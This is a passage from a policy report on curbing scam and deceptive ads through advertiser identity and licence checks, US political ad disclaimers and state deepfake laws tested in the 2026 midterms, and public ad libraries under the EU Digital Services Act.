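The rule has been spreading. According to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*, Meta introduced its check for Indian securities ads in mid-2025 and expanded verification for campaigns in Thailand that October, but did not publish figures on how well verification worked. In December 2026, the European Commission named advertiser verification as one possible remedy in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

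Scam advertisers can also move from one platform to the next because there is no standard check, according to the US campaign group Check My Ads (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026).

### Identity checks and licence checks

Singapore first tried verifying only the buyers that looked risky. During this trial, reports of scam ads on Facebook rose by 12% between June and December 2024, according to Stomp's *Meta facing fine of up to $1m*. On Facebook Marketplace, where users sell goods to each other, e-commerce scams fell by around 55% from June to November. Meta checked only buyers of paid ads, whereas the police also counted unpaid posts, as The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025) noted, so the 12% rise is weak evidence against verification. The rise still led Meta to promise to verify every Facebook advertiser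 by the end of June 2025.

Scams through ads continued after that date. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against the impersonation of senior officials, and those scams declined. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026), fraudsters then impersonated people the order didn't cover, so the police issued a second one. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements* (2026) counted at least 246 phishing cases since July 2026, with losses of at least $1.4 million, from ads on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Later, in October 2026, the force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) warned of Facebook ads in which AI-generated officers offered to recover victims' money.

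Singapore has ordered Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check advertisers against government-issued records and block unlicensed financial firms by 31 January 2027, or risk fines of up to S$1 million (Chee, 2026). Advertisers can be incorporated anywhere, as long as they hold the local licence or act for a firm that does, according to Finance Magnates' *Singapore Orders Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to Block Unauthorized Financial Ads*.

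A licence check is stricter than an identity check because a fraudster with a genuine passport can pass an identity check but cannot show permission to sell investments. Since 2021, Google has generally accepted ads for financial services in the United Kingdom only from firms authorised by the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* describes extending this approach to more countries and reports that Google had blocked or removed 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide. That total does not give a separate UK figure or compare losses before and after, so it cannot show how much fraud the UK rule prevented.

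A platform can apply a licence check only to ads it recognises as financial. If a buyer presents an investment scam as a news report, as the Canadian fraudsters did, the platform won't check for a licence unless ad review identifies it as a financial ad.

### Borrowed accounts and forged papers

Fraudsters can also avoid a check by using an account someone else has already opened. Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, tested this in late 2025 with ads that asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He approached three agencies that resell access to Meta ad accounts, two of which were listed in Meta's partner directory. He gave them his real name and told them he did not intend to follow Meta's rules.

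All three agencies accepted him. Each charged a sign-up fee of $30 or less, in cryptocurrency, plus a commission slightly higher than usual. Within hours he had three accounts, each showing the name of a Chinese agency. When an ad from an official agency partner's account is flagged, a person must review it before Meta takes it down. The ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and more than three dozen wrote in to ask about the offer. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta deleted the directory and put the programme and some of the partners under review.

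Horwitz's sign-up fees were a small fraction of the $500 that the illustrative scam campaign could afford to pay for each replacement account. Checking the agency's identity would not have helped, because the agency was who it said it was.

But Meta's system did not let Horwitz choose Taiwan or Singapore. The duty to verify worked in both places, even for an account with an agency's protections. The test does not show how well it would work against a buyer who lies, because Horwitz submitted no false documents.

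Taiwan's rule that an agency must identify its client is meant to close this gap, but the agency can itself be part of the fraud. According to King of Computer Media, Meta found an advertising company in Tainan publishing large numbers of ads in which fake investment experts drew people into chat groups elsewhere. Prosecutors and police then broke up the group behind it. Verification still makes such cases easier to pursue, because it gives investigators a registered company with an address instead of an email account and an invented birthdate.

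Fraudsters can also stockpile pages for later scams. *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after a tip from the Singapore police, Meta acted against 3.64 million "shell pages", dormant pages that it considered ready for use in scams. A stock of old pages saves fraudsters from having to build a new one after each ban, though a page is not an ad account, so they still need a verified buyer to pay for the ads.

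AI-made identity documents weaken the first step of the check, the copy of a passport or certificate. These copies now cost almost nothing to fake, so the result depends on the second test. A one-time code proves only that the buyer controls a phone. Comparing the name with a bank account or a digital certificate is much stronger, because the forger would also have to deceive the bank or the certificate's issuer. For checks by live video, Taiwan's rules require the platform to guard against recorded clips, masks and simulated faces. Singapore's new code also protects against forgery, since a convincing picture of an identity card is useless if the government's records contain no such person.

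Even a perfect forgery detector would miss someone who lends a real identity for money. A person using the WhatsApp account of Bluefocus, one of the agencies Horwitz approached, offered him $500 to help create fake US accounts. The message did not say how many accounts, so the offer is only a rough guide to what a borrowed American identity is worth to such a business. The figures from Taiwan and Singapore don't separate forged papers from borrowed ones, so they don't show which problem is larger.

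Identity checks raise a fraudster's costs, but they don't make advertisers honest. Before the 2024 law, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much rule-breaking advertising as verified ones, according to a Meta analysis. Verified advertisers still accounted for a good deal of it.

### Who bears the cost

Meta estimates that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost from blocked advertisers, or about $7.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue. Some of that lost revenue would come from fraudsters. Meta's documents also mention a smaller concern, that free checks for everyone would undercut Verified for Business, a badge with identity checks and better customer support that costs up to $349.99 a month.

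The duty has so far cost Meta little in Taiwan and Singapore because ads blocked there earned money elsewhere, which a worldwide rule would prevent. This helps to explain why the company adopted a policy its documents call "reactive only", verifying all advertisers only where lawmakers insist. Staff estimated that they could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. Hong Kong accepted a voluntary charter instead of compulsory checks on financial advertisers. Japan also imposed no duty; Meta had cleaned up the results of the ad-library searches that regulators there were running.

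Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and "works best in concert with other, higher-impact tools". He also said that Meta had rejected the outside firm that quoted at least $20 per advertiser because its process took too long, regardless of price, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. In Meta's own tests, verification removed up to 29% of scam ads at once, which supports Stone's point that it is not a complete solution. But that reduction is worth having even if other measures remove more, and Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that know-your-customer checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

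Small advertisers have a better objection, because a flat fee would cost them proportionally more than it costs fraudsters. If a platform passed on the $20 fee for the check, a florist who spends $50 on one ad would pay 40% more, while a fraudster who gets $500 of ads out of each account would pay only 4% more. The florist may also lose a few days waiting for approval before Mother's Day. The platform could absorb the fee without weakening the check, because having to find a new identity for each account is what deters the fraudster.

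Governments and platforms have mostly answered this objection by sorting buyers according to risk, as in Meta's ice cream shop example. Taiwan's duties apply only to platforms above a certain size, which are supposed to match the verification method to the buyer's risk. This sorting is weak because fraudsters pose as small shops, and Taiwan's shopping scams show how profitable that can be. Google's approach may suit small buyers better, because an unproven account can start advertising at once but cannot reach many people.

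Another drawback is that platforms can block legitimate users by mistake. Taiwan's law encourages them to block when in doubt, because it protects them from damages claims when steps they take to comply with it harm a user. King of Computer Media complained that Meta's AI was already locking ordinary people's accounts "with no avenue for appeal". A right to a quick human review would cost platforms money, but it would deal with the worst of these cases.

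Anonymous speakers object to verification more on principle than because of its cost. Someone who buys an ad criticising a powerful local employer may have good reason to hide their identity. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. One reply is that verification applies only to paid distribution, so anyone can still post anonymously for free. Another is that a platform can check a name without publishing it, just as a publisher can know the real name of an author who uses a pseudonym.

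Keeping an advertiser's name private protects them from neighbours and employers, but not from the state. Under Taiwan's law, platforms have three days to hand over data that police request in a fraud investigation. Such records help catch fraudsters, but in a country that prosecutes dissent they would expose critics. Limiting compulsory verification to commercial and financial ads would avoid most of this danger, though it would leave deceptive political ads to other rules.

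## Disclaimers on political ads

In the United States, the main rule for buyers of political ads is that they must include a disclaimer naming who paid, which leaves voters to judge the message. Since 2019, many states have also regulated AI fakes in campaigns, usually by requiring an AI label. The November 2026 midterms were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads, so they are the best test so far of both rules.

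### Who has to name themselves

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, requires political committees, such as candidates' campaigns, parties and super PACs, to put a disclaimer on all their public advertising. Other buyers, including companies, nonprofits and individuals, need one only if the ad urges people to vote for or against a federal candidate, asks for political donations, or counts as an "electioneering communication". That term covers television and radio ads that name a federal candidate, run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and reach that candidate's voters. It does not cover online ads.

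A campaign's own ad must say that the campaign paid for it. An outside group must give its name and an address, phone number or website, and say that no candidate authorised the ad. On television, the written disclaimer must be at least 4% of the picture's height and stay on screen for at least four seconds, and candidates must also say that they approve the message.

For years, the FEC required disclaimers on online political ads only if someone paid to place them on another person's website. A 2022 rule extended the requirement to paid ads on any "digital device, application, or advertising platform", including phone apps (Davis+Gilbert, *Exposing the Truth Behind Deepfakes in Political Ads*, 2023). If a full disclaimer would take up more than a quarter of an ad, the buyer can instead run a short notice that leads to the full text in one step.

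"Paid" refers to the cost of placing content, not of making it. If a nonprofit pays an agency $50,000 for a video urging people to vote against a senator and posts it on its own Facebook page, federal law requires no disclaimer, because the nonprofit paid Facebook nothing. If it spends $50 to run the same video as an ad, it must name itself. The FEC also dropped proposed wording about content "promoted" for a fee, which left most payments to influencers outside the rule.

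Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money in connection with any federal, state or local election. A federal court upheld the ban in Bluman v. FEC (2011), but read it to cover only ads that tell people how to vote, not ads about issues. Many of the ads that Russian buyers placed in 2016 dealt with race, guns or immigration and did not tell anyone how to vote. Requiring a disclaimer would also have done little about these ads, because the buyers could have signed it with the false names they were already using.

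### What federal law leaves out

A political ad can carry a fully compliant disclaimer and still show a candidate saying things the candidate never said. Federal law does not require such ads to be true or their sponsors to disclose the use of AI.

The closest federal rule bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as a rival's campaign. In 2023 the FEC took comments on a petition to state explicitly that this ban covers deceptive AI ads. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule and said the existing ban applies whatever technology the candidate uses. The ban covers a fake message that pretends to come from a rival's campaign, but it is a poor fit for an attack ad that a candidate runs under their own name. The FEC lost its quorum in May 2025, and without one it cannot adopt rules or open investigations.

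The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ruled in February 2024 that cloned voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so callers need consent to use them. Later that year it proposed that stations ask political advertisers whether their ads use AI and announce the answer on air. The proposal did not become a rule, and Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (September 2026) noted that no federal mandate for AI disclaimers existed. Federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, which leaves them little room to act on those ads themselves, but they can refuse ads from outside groups.

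Congress has considered requiring AI labels since at least 2023, when Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the REAL Political Ads Act, but has not passed a requirement. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they retook Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, they won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

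### State labels

Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes as of 9 January 2026. Later counts are 30 or higher. More than half of the 28 laws apply only within a set number of days before an election. Most of these exempt material that carries a disclosure, but those in three states do not.

The laws differ most in whom they hold responsible. Texas passed the first one in 2019, and it targets the maker. As quoted in González's *H.B. No. 401*, the offence applies to a person who "creates a deep fake video" and causes its publication within 30 days of an election, intending to hurt a candidate or sway the result. On a literal reading, a sponsor who hires an agency to make the video causes its publication but doesn't create it, though prosecutors could probably charge both as partners in the offence. An older part of the same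 section, set out in Guidry's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST*, instead covers the buyer, meaning anyone who contracts to publish political advertising that claims to come from a source other than its true one.

Oregon requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. In 2024, California instead made anyone who knowingly and maliciously distributed deceptive election material liable for it (AB 2839) and required large platforms to block or label such material (AB 2655). Federal courts have since stopped the state from enforcing AB 2839 against anyone and AB 2655 against the platforms that sued.

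Penalties vary widely by state. A violation in Texas can bring up to a year in jail. In Oregon, the state has to persuade a judge that a violation occurred, and the judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000.

### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, began counting AI-made ads in 2026. It searched for ads with AI disclaimers, followed news reports, and had its own staff look for AI images and deepfakes. It published three counts before the election.

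| Wesleyan count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| Ads through 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites the journalism institute Poynter for the final figure and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

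*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the ads had run in 34 states, while only 30 states required some kind of AI disclaimer, and many of those rules apply only close to an election. The 73% of ads without a label is therefore not a measure of how many broke the law. Some of the uses were also trivial. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions AI footage of a handshake, for which a campaign would once have used a stock clip, as well as full likenesses of candidates.

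The fall in the labelled share from 48% to 27% may also partly reflect a change in how ads were found. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) explained that its staff had only just begun looking through ads themselves in May, so the first count relied on disclaimers and news reports, and searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads first. The true labelled share in October was probably below 27%, because subtle AI ads without labels are the hardest to find. In the September count, 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending lacked a label, so bigger ad buys were labelled less often.

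These campaigns were expensive even with free generation. The 220 ads had an average of about $620,000 behind them, presumably almost all for airtime and ad space. Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026), but those savings were in production. A $10,000 fine would have added less than 2% to the cost of the average ad.

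The figures also show that time windows can miss early spending. Sponsors had spent about $80 million by the September count, which came out exactly 60 days before the general election. If the final $187 million was counted in the same way, a 60-day window before the general election would have missed at least 43% of the money. Some of that spending fell inside the separate windows that states apply before primaries. Even so, a sponsor who can make a new fake at any time can easily release it the day before a window opens.

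### The Talarico ads

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was the most prominent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second online ad in which a lifelike AI copy of Talarico read out posts he had written in 2013 and 2021. The posts were real, but Dale found in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that the copy also made new remarks, such as "oh, this one is so touching", and that there was no evidence Talarico had ever made them.

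The sponsor identified itself and labelled the ad. The words "AI GENERATED" stayed on screen for nearly the whole video, in small, mostly faint letters in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, told Dale that he had missed them on first viewing. Federal rules set a minimum size and duration for the payer's name on television, but nothing comparable applied to the AI label. According to the Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs*, a note written by users on X gave viewers a plainer warning that the video was "(deepfake), not Talarico speaking".

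In June a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads in a few days. One dressed Talarico like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and had him sing about transgender children. According to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), the lyrics implied that he supported changing the gender of "all your offspring", though he had said that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad showed him unrolling a welcome mat at the border, though he had called for both a welcome mat and "a lock on the door".

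The ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, and Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) put the cost of the campaign behind the singing ad at six figures. Federal law did not require a nonprofit to name itself in an online ad unless the ad told people how to vote or asked for money. Nonprofits of this kind usually don't have to reveal their donors, so even when the name appears, "Citizens for Sanity" may be all a voter learns about the source of the money.

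In September the campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, released an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico accused Paxton of lying and promised to use no AI in his own ads in an interview for CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*.

Between 8 and 27 September, Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on ads apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the party, while outside groups accounted for 82.5% of the more than $112 million spent on the race (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The fake Talarico appeared on Paxton's X account, where posting is free, and drew national news coverage. A rule that applies only to paid placement would have missed much of that audience.

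None of these ads first appeared within 30 days of the general election, so the Texas deepfake law did not apply to their release. For the same reason, it did not apply when Dan Patrick, the state's lieutenant governor, posted an AI ad over Labor Day weekend. The ad showed an AI version of his Democratic challenger, Vikki Goodwin, proposing a "brisket tax" at a football game, as the San Antonio Current reported. Freemon and Dial (2026), in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*, reported on 22 September, 42 days before the election, that Goodwin had filed a criminal complaint over two of Patrick's AI ads. The deepfake offence could have applied only if somebody kept distributing the ads into October.

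Texas legislators had chances to close the gap. González's bill would have deleted the 30-day limit, and Talarico's own *H.B. No. 2795* would have extended the offence to misleading images. A third bill, HB 366, would have required AI disclosure in political ads. It passed the state House in 2025 but, according to the Dallas Observer, never got a committee assignment in the Senate, which Patrick controls. HB 366 might have forced a label onto ads such as one from Senator John Cornyn's campaign that showed a Republican rival as a show dog, which The Texas Tribune found carried no disclosure. It might also have improved the faint label on the March ad, depending on how strictly officials enforced the size and contrast of the text.

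### The Oregon investigation

Oregon's law isn't limited to the last month of a campaign, but it has been difficult to decide what counts as a deepfake under it. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress in the May 2026 primary, posted unlabelled AI videos on his campaign's Facebook account. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one in which Governor Tina Kotek, with glowing red eyes, and Representative Janelle Bynum, with claws, menace children at a Satanic ritual. The video had more than 300,000 views by July. At an illustrative price of one cent per impression, buying that many views would have cost about $3,000.

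On 15 May, a Democratic candidate in another district asked the state to investigate. Lockwood lost the primary days later, and the Secretary of State's office was still investigating in July. The law had been in force since before the 2024 election, and this was one of the first two investigations under it in 2026. The other concerns a county candidate who may have used AI images of herself.

The law requires disclosure only for a depiction that "a reasonable person would believe" shows a real individual doing something that did not occur, and it exempts satire and parody. Lockwood denies breaking it and cited the satire exemption in his response to the state. The argument has some force, since viewers spotted the AI at once and complained about it in the comments. But the standard gives the most protection to the most lurid attacks, which can still leave an impression. For example, a video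 of Bynum with claws might not need a label, though one of Bynum calmly admitting to a small lie would.

Oregon's slow enforcement is the more serious problem for a label rule. A candidate can post dozens of videos in a week, while the state investigates them after a complaint, asks for a response, and then has to go to court. A fine imposed after the vote comes too late to inform voters, and it deters only sponsors who expect to run again or care about their record.

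### What labels do to voters

In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some without a label and others with the text that Florida or Michigan requires. Florida's text discloses that generative AI made the ad in whole or in part, while Michigan's warns that the ad depicts speech or conduct that did not occur. The labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the ad, mainly for attack ads. The effect could be smaller in an actual race, where voters know more about the candidates and have party loyalties.

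If labels hurt the sponsor, campaigns have a reason to omit them wherever the law allows, which is consistent with the low share of labelled ads in the midterms. As with labels on commercial ads, the harm falls only on sponsors who comply.

The evidence that labels protect viewers from false belief is weaker. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some saw a label saying an AI had written the text, some saw one saying a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds. An argument can be sound even if a machine wrote it, so this result is better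 evidence about AI-written text than about fake footage.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested something closer to an attack ad in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three fairly small experiments, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had been warned that the specific video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The people in these videos were not politicians, but the March ad worked in a similar way, since its sponsor expected viewers to remember the words even though they knew the face was fake.

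Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a different drawback. In experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, an "AI-generated" label made news headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The label lowered trust about a third as much as a label calling the headline false. Participants evidently took it as a mild warning about the content, though it only described how the headline was made.

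Labels on some ads may also make people trust the rest too much. If 100 out of 1,000 political ads use AI and sponsors label 27 of them, 73 of the 973 unlabelled ads use AI. A missing label should therefore lower a careful viewer's estimate of the chance that an ad uses AI only from 10% to 7.5%. A viewer who assumes that campaigns obey a general labelling rule would trust those 73 ads more than before the rule existed.

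Voters want limits. In a poll for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sponsors evidently did not expect that disapproval to make them lose the election.

### Why courts treat disclaimers and bans differently

The case for disclaimers rests on Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court decision best known for letting corporations spend freely on elections. Citizens United had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it without a disclaimer, but eight of the nine justices ruled against it on this point. The Court reasoned that disclaimers may burden speech but "do not prevent anyone from speaking", and that voters have an interest in knowing who is behind a message before an election. A disclaimer rule must bear a substantial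 relation to an important public interest, which is an easier test to pass than the one for a ban on political speech. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that people whose names become public may face retaliation.

Courts treat bans on false political content much more harshly than disclaimer requirements. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as a general exception to free speech. Federal appeals courts then struck down Ohio and Minnesota laws that punished false statements in campaigns.

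California's AB 2839 drew the same objection. It covered deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued the day the governor signed it. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He reasoned mainly that voters and rival speakers can answer a misleading video themselves, so the state did not need to suppress it.

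The law allowed satire if it carried a label at least as large as the biggest other text on screen, which would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. Mendez considered that requirement a burden on the joke itself. In the first order, though, Mendez left in place the law's requirement of a spoken disclosure in audio. That is modest evidence that a court hostile to a ban may accept a proportionate label.

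Mendez struck down AB 2655, the law on platforms, on the narrower ground that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state law. According to Ballotpedia, the ruling covered X and Rumble, a video platform that had joined the challenge, and did not decide the free-speech arguments. California appealed in September 2025. Putting the duty on an ad's sponsor avoids the conflict, because Section 230 does not protect people from liability for their own ads.

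Maryland required websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish details about the buyers of political ads and keep records for state inspectors. In Washington Post v. McManus (2019), a federal appeals court sided with newspapers that challenged the law, partly because a site that earns little from political ads can avoid the burden by refusing them. Sponsors have a stronger reason to comply because they want their ads to run.

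A duty on the payer would probably survive a court challenge better than a ban on content, but an AI label is harder to defend than a "paid for by" line. The payer's name identifies the speaker, and Citizens United recognised an interest in that information. An AI label describes how the sponsor made the message, and many such laws apply only once somebody has judged whether the content is realistic, deceptive or satirical. A court could treat the label as the government forcing speakers to disparage their own ads. The New York University experiment would help a challenger, because it suggests that the label reduces support for the speaker. If labels also fail to correct false beliefs, the state would have a harder time showing that the burden serves its purpose.

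A legislature could reduce these risks by covering only paid ads, requiring the label only on realistic footage of real people, and setting a fixed, legible label size that leaves room for the message. But a rule limited to paid ads would miss a good deal, including Paxton's posts, Lockwood's videos, and any sponsor who gives a false name.

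## Public ad libraries

A disclaimer reaches only the people who see the ad, but an ad library also lets others look it up, including a candidate the ad attacks or a celebrity whose face a fraudster has used. A library might have helped Ben Fogle's lawyers find the fake crypto endorsements if it had included those ads and kept them long enough.

### What a library records

For each political ad in the United States, Meta's library shows the text, link, page that ran the ad, funder's name, dates, and estimates of how much the buyer spent and how often the ad appeared. It also breaks down the audience by age group, gender and state. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) used these fields to study 8,047 ads from October 2024. Because Meta gives spending and impressions only as ranges, the study used the midpoints. It also cautions that the audience figures describe who saw an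 ad, which may differ from whom the buyer wanted to reach. *Mapping Compliance* (2025) explains that showing a political message costs more when it doesn't match the user's interests. An audience of mostly older men may therefore reflect the buyer's choice or the platform's prices.

Adding up the spending ranges leaves a lot of uncertainty. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, collected 4.2 million political ads from 2020 and early 2021 and could only narrow the total spent on them to between $944 million and $1.43 billion.

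Reporters and researchers use ad libraries the most. Indicator's *Supercharge your skills for 2026* describes how its reporters found thousands of ads for nudify apps, many of which listed Chinese companies in their transparency information. In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) combined Meta's library with a separate dataset on targeting, 11 million ads in all. They found that much of the advertising that played down the case for climate rules came from groups with undisclosed links to the fossil fuel industry. The library named the groups, but the researchers had to find the links themselves.

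Ad libraries can also record whether ads use AI. Meta requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and archives these disclosures, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). The study had to detect AI content by analyzing writing style and images, and it recommends a central repository of such data for enforcement agencies, journalists and researchers.

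### Voluntary libraries and Article 39

No federal law in the United States requires online platforms to keep an ad library. The Honest Ads Act, which senators introduced in 2017 after the Russian ads came to light, would have required one for political ads, but Congress never passed it. Meta opened its library voluntarily in 2018, Google soon followed, and each company decides what to include.

Facebook's early rules in Europe were voluntary too. In 2019 it told political advertisers that they could run ads only in the country where it had authorised them. Three weeks later it temporarily exempted the main pages of the European Parliament and the European parties, according to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025).

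The European Union (EU) legally requires ad libraries, which had been left to platforms' discretion. Article 39 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a searchable library of every ad, whatever it sells, and to let researchers query it with software. The article has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

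| | Meta's US library: political ads | Meta's US library: other ads | Article 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the ad | Name in the disclaimer | Page name | Payer and beneficiary |
| Spending | Range | Not shown | Not required |
| Audience size | Range of impressions | Not shown | Number of people reached |
| Targeting | Age, gender and state of viewers | Not shown | Main criteria, including excluded groups |
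| Kept for | Seven years | While the ad runs | One year after the ad last ran |

The European duty is much better for investigating scams, because an ad for a fake investment platform is not classified as political. In the United States, such an ad leaves Meta's library when it stops running, which may be only hours after it started.

Under Article 39, when a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the library must replace the ad's content, payer and beneficiary with the reason for the removal. This avoids republishing illegal material, but it also hides the buyer's name in the cases where a victim or reporter would most want it.

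Compliance was poor at first. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, and CheckFirst, a Finnish company that researches disinformation, tested the ad libraries of 12 services for Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* in 2024. Meta named both payer and beneficiary, while most of the others named only an "advertiser" or "sponsor". CheckFirst concluded that no platform's tool was fully adequate and that every company used a different data format, which makes it hard to follow one buyer across platforms. Deck (2024) reported that the worst failings were at X and at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

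In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark, which misled users about who was verified, its refusal to give researchers public data, and its inadequate ad library. The library left out the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that paid for them, and delays made it hard to use. On the same day the Commission accepted TikTok's binding promises to repair its own ad library and did not fine it.

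X's repairs have been slow. It had 90 working days to fix the library (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It promised better search functions, faster responses and more information about ads (CDE Almería, *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although its advisory board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will check the results (The Star, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X is also challenging the fine in court, and in September the US government asked to intervene on its side (BNN Bloomberg, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026).

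### What auditors found missing

A public ad library can be easy to search and still omit important ads. An auditor needs a second source of ads to find out what is missing.

*Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020) collected ads from volunteers during Brazil's 2018 election. More than 2,000 people installed a browser extension that copied the ads in their Facebook feeds, and 715 of them used it actively. The researchers trained a classifier on about 10,000 political ads and 10,000 others. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of non-political ads, it caught 78% of the political ones.

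Among 38,110 different ads from the campaign period that buyers had not declared political, the classifier flagged 835 as political. Of 300 flagged ads checked by hand, 19 were not political and two were unclear. If the rest of the 835 were similar, about 780 were political. The classifier missed about a fifth of such ads, so the total among the 38,110 was probably near 1,000. Facebook's library held a matching text for only 34 of the 835.

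Some of these buyers were not hiding, since 90 of the ads included the electoral notice or tax number that Brazilian law requires. These buyers had followed the law but skipped Facebook's form. Others were not allowed to buy election ads, which the law reserved for candidates, parties and coalitions. The audit can't measure what share of all political ads went undeclared, because the extension didn't collect the declared ones. The volunteers were also people who had heard of the project, not a random sample.

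Le Pochat and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Facebook's official data feed for researchers returned only ads already known to be political, so they scraped the public website. Every day from July 2020 to February 2021, they collected the active ads of every page that had recently run a political ad, and they checked each ad again 14 days after it first appeared.

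Of the ads that buyers had not declared, Facebook or the researchers classed 189,641 as political. Facebook was right about 32,487 of them, missed 116,963 and wrongly flagged about 40,191. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, by the same team, therefore gives an error rate of 83%.

That figure leaves out the political ads that buyers declared correctly, which were the great majority. The missed ads came to less than 3% of all the political ads that the researchers found. Among clearly political pages, Facebook missed under 1% of ads in the United States and up to 45% in Malaysia. The researchers extrapolated the number of false alarms from 300 flagged US ads that they read themselves. They judged 55% not to be political, including ads for a shop called "Mayors", and could not agree on another 23%. One kind of doubtful case was an ad for a house with a candidate's sign in the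 yard.

When Facebook did catch an undeclared ad, it usually did so within two days, but by then these ads had collected more than two billion impressions. Facebook added them to the library with a note that they had run without a disclaimer, so anyone could see the ads but not who had paid for them. The auditors also missed about 366,000 political ads that started and finished between two of their daily visits.

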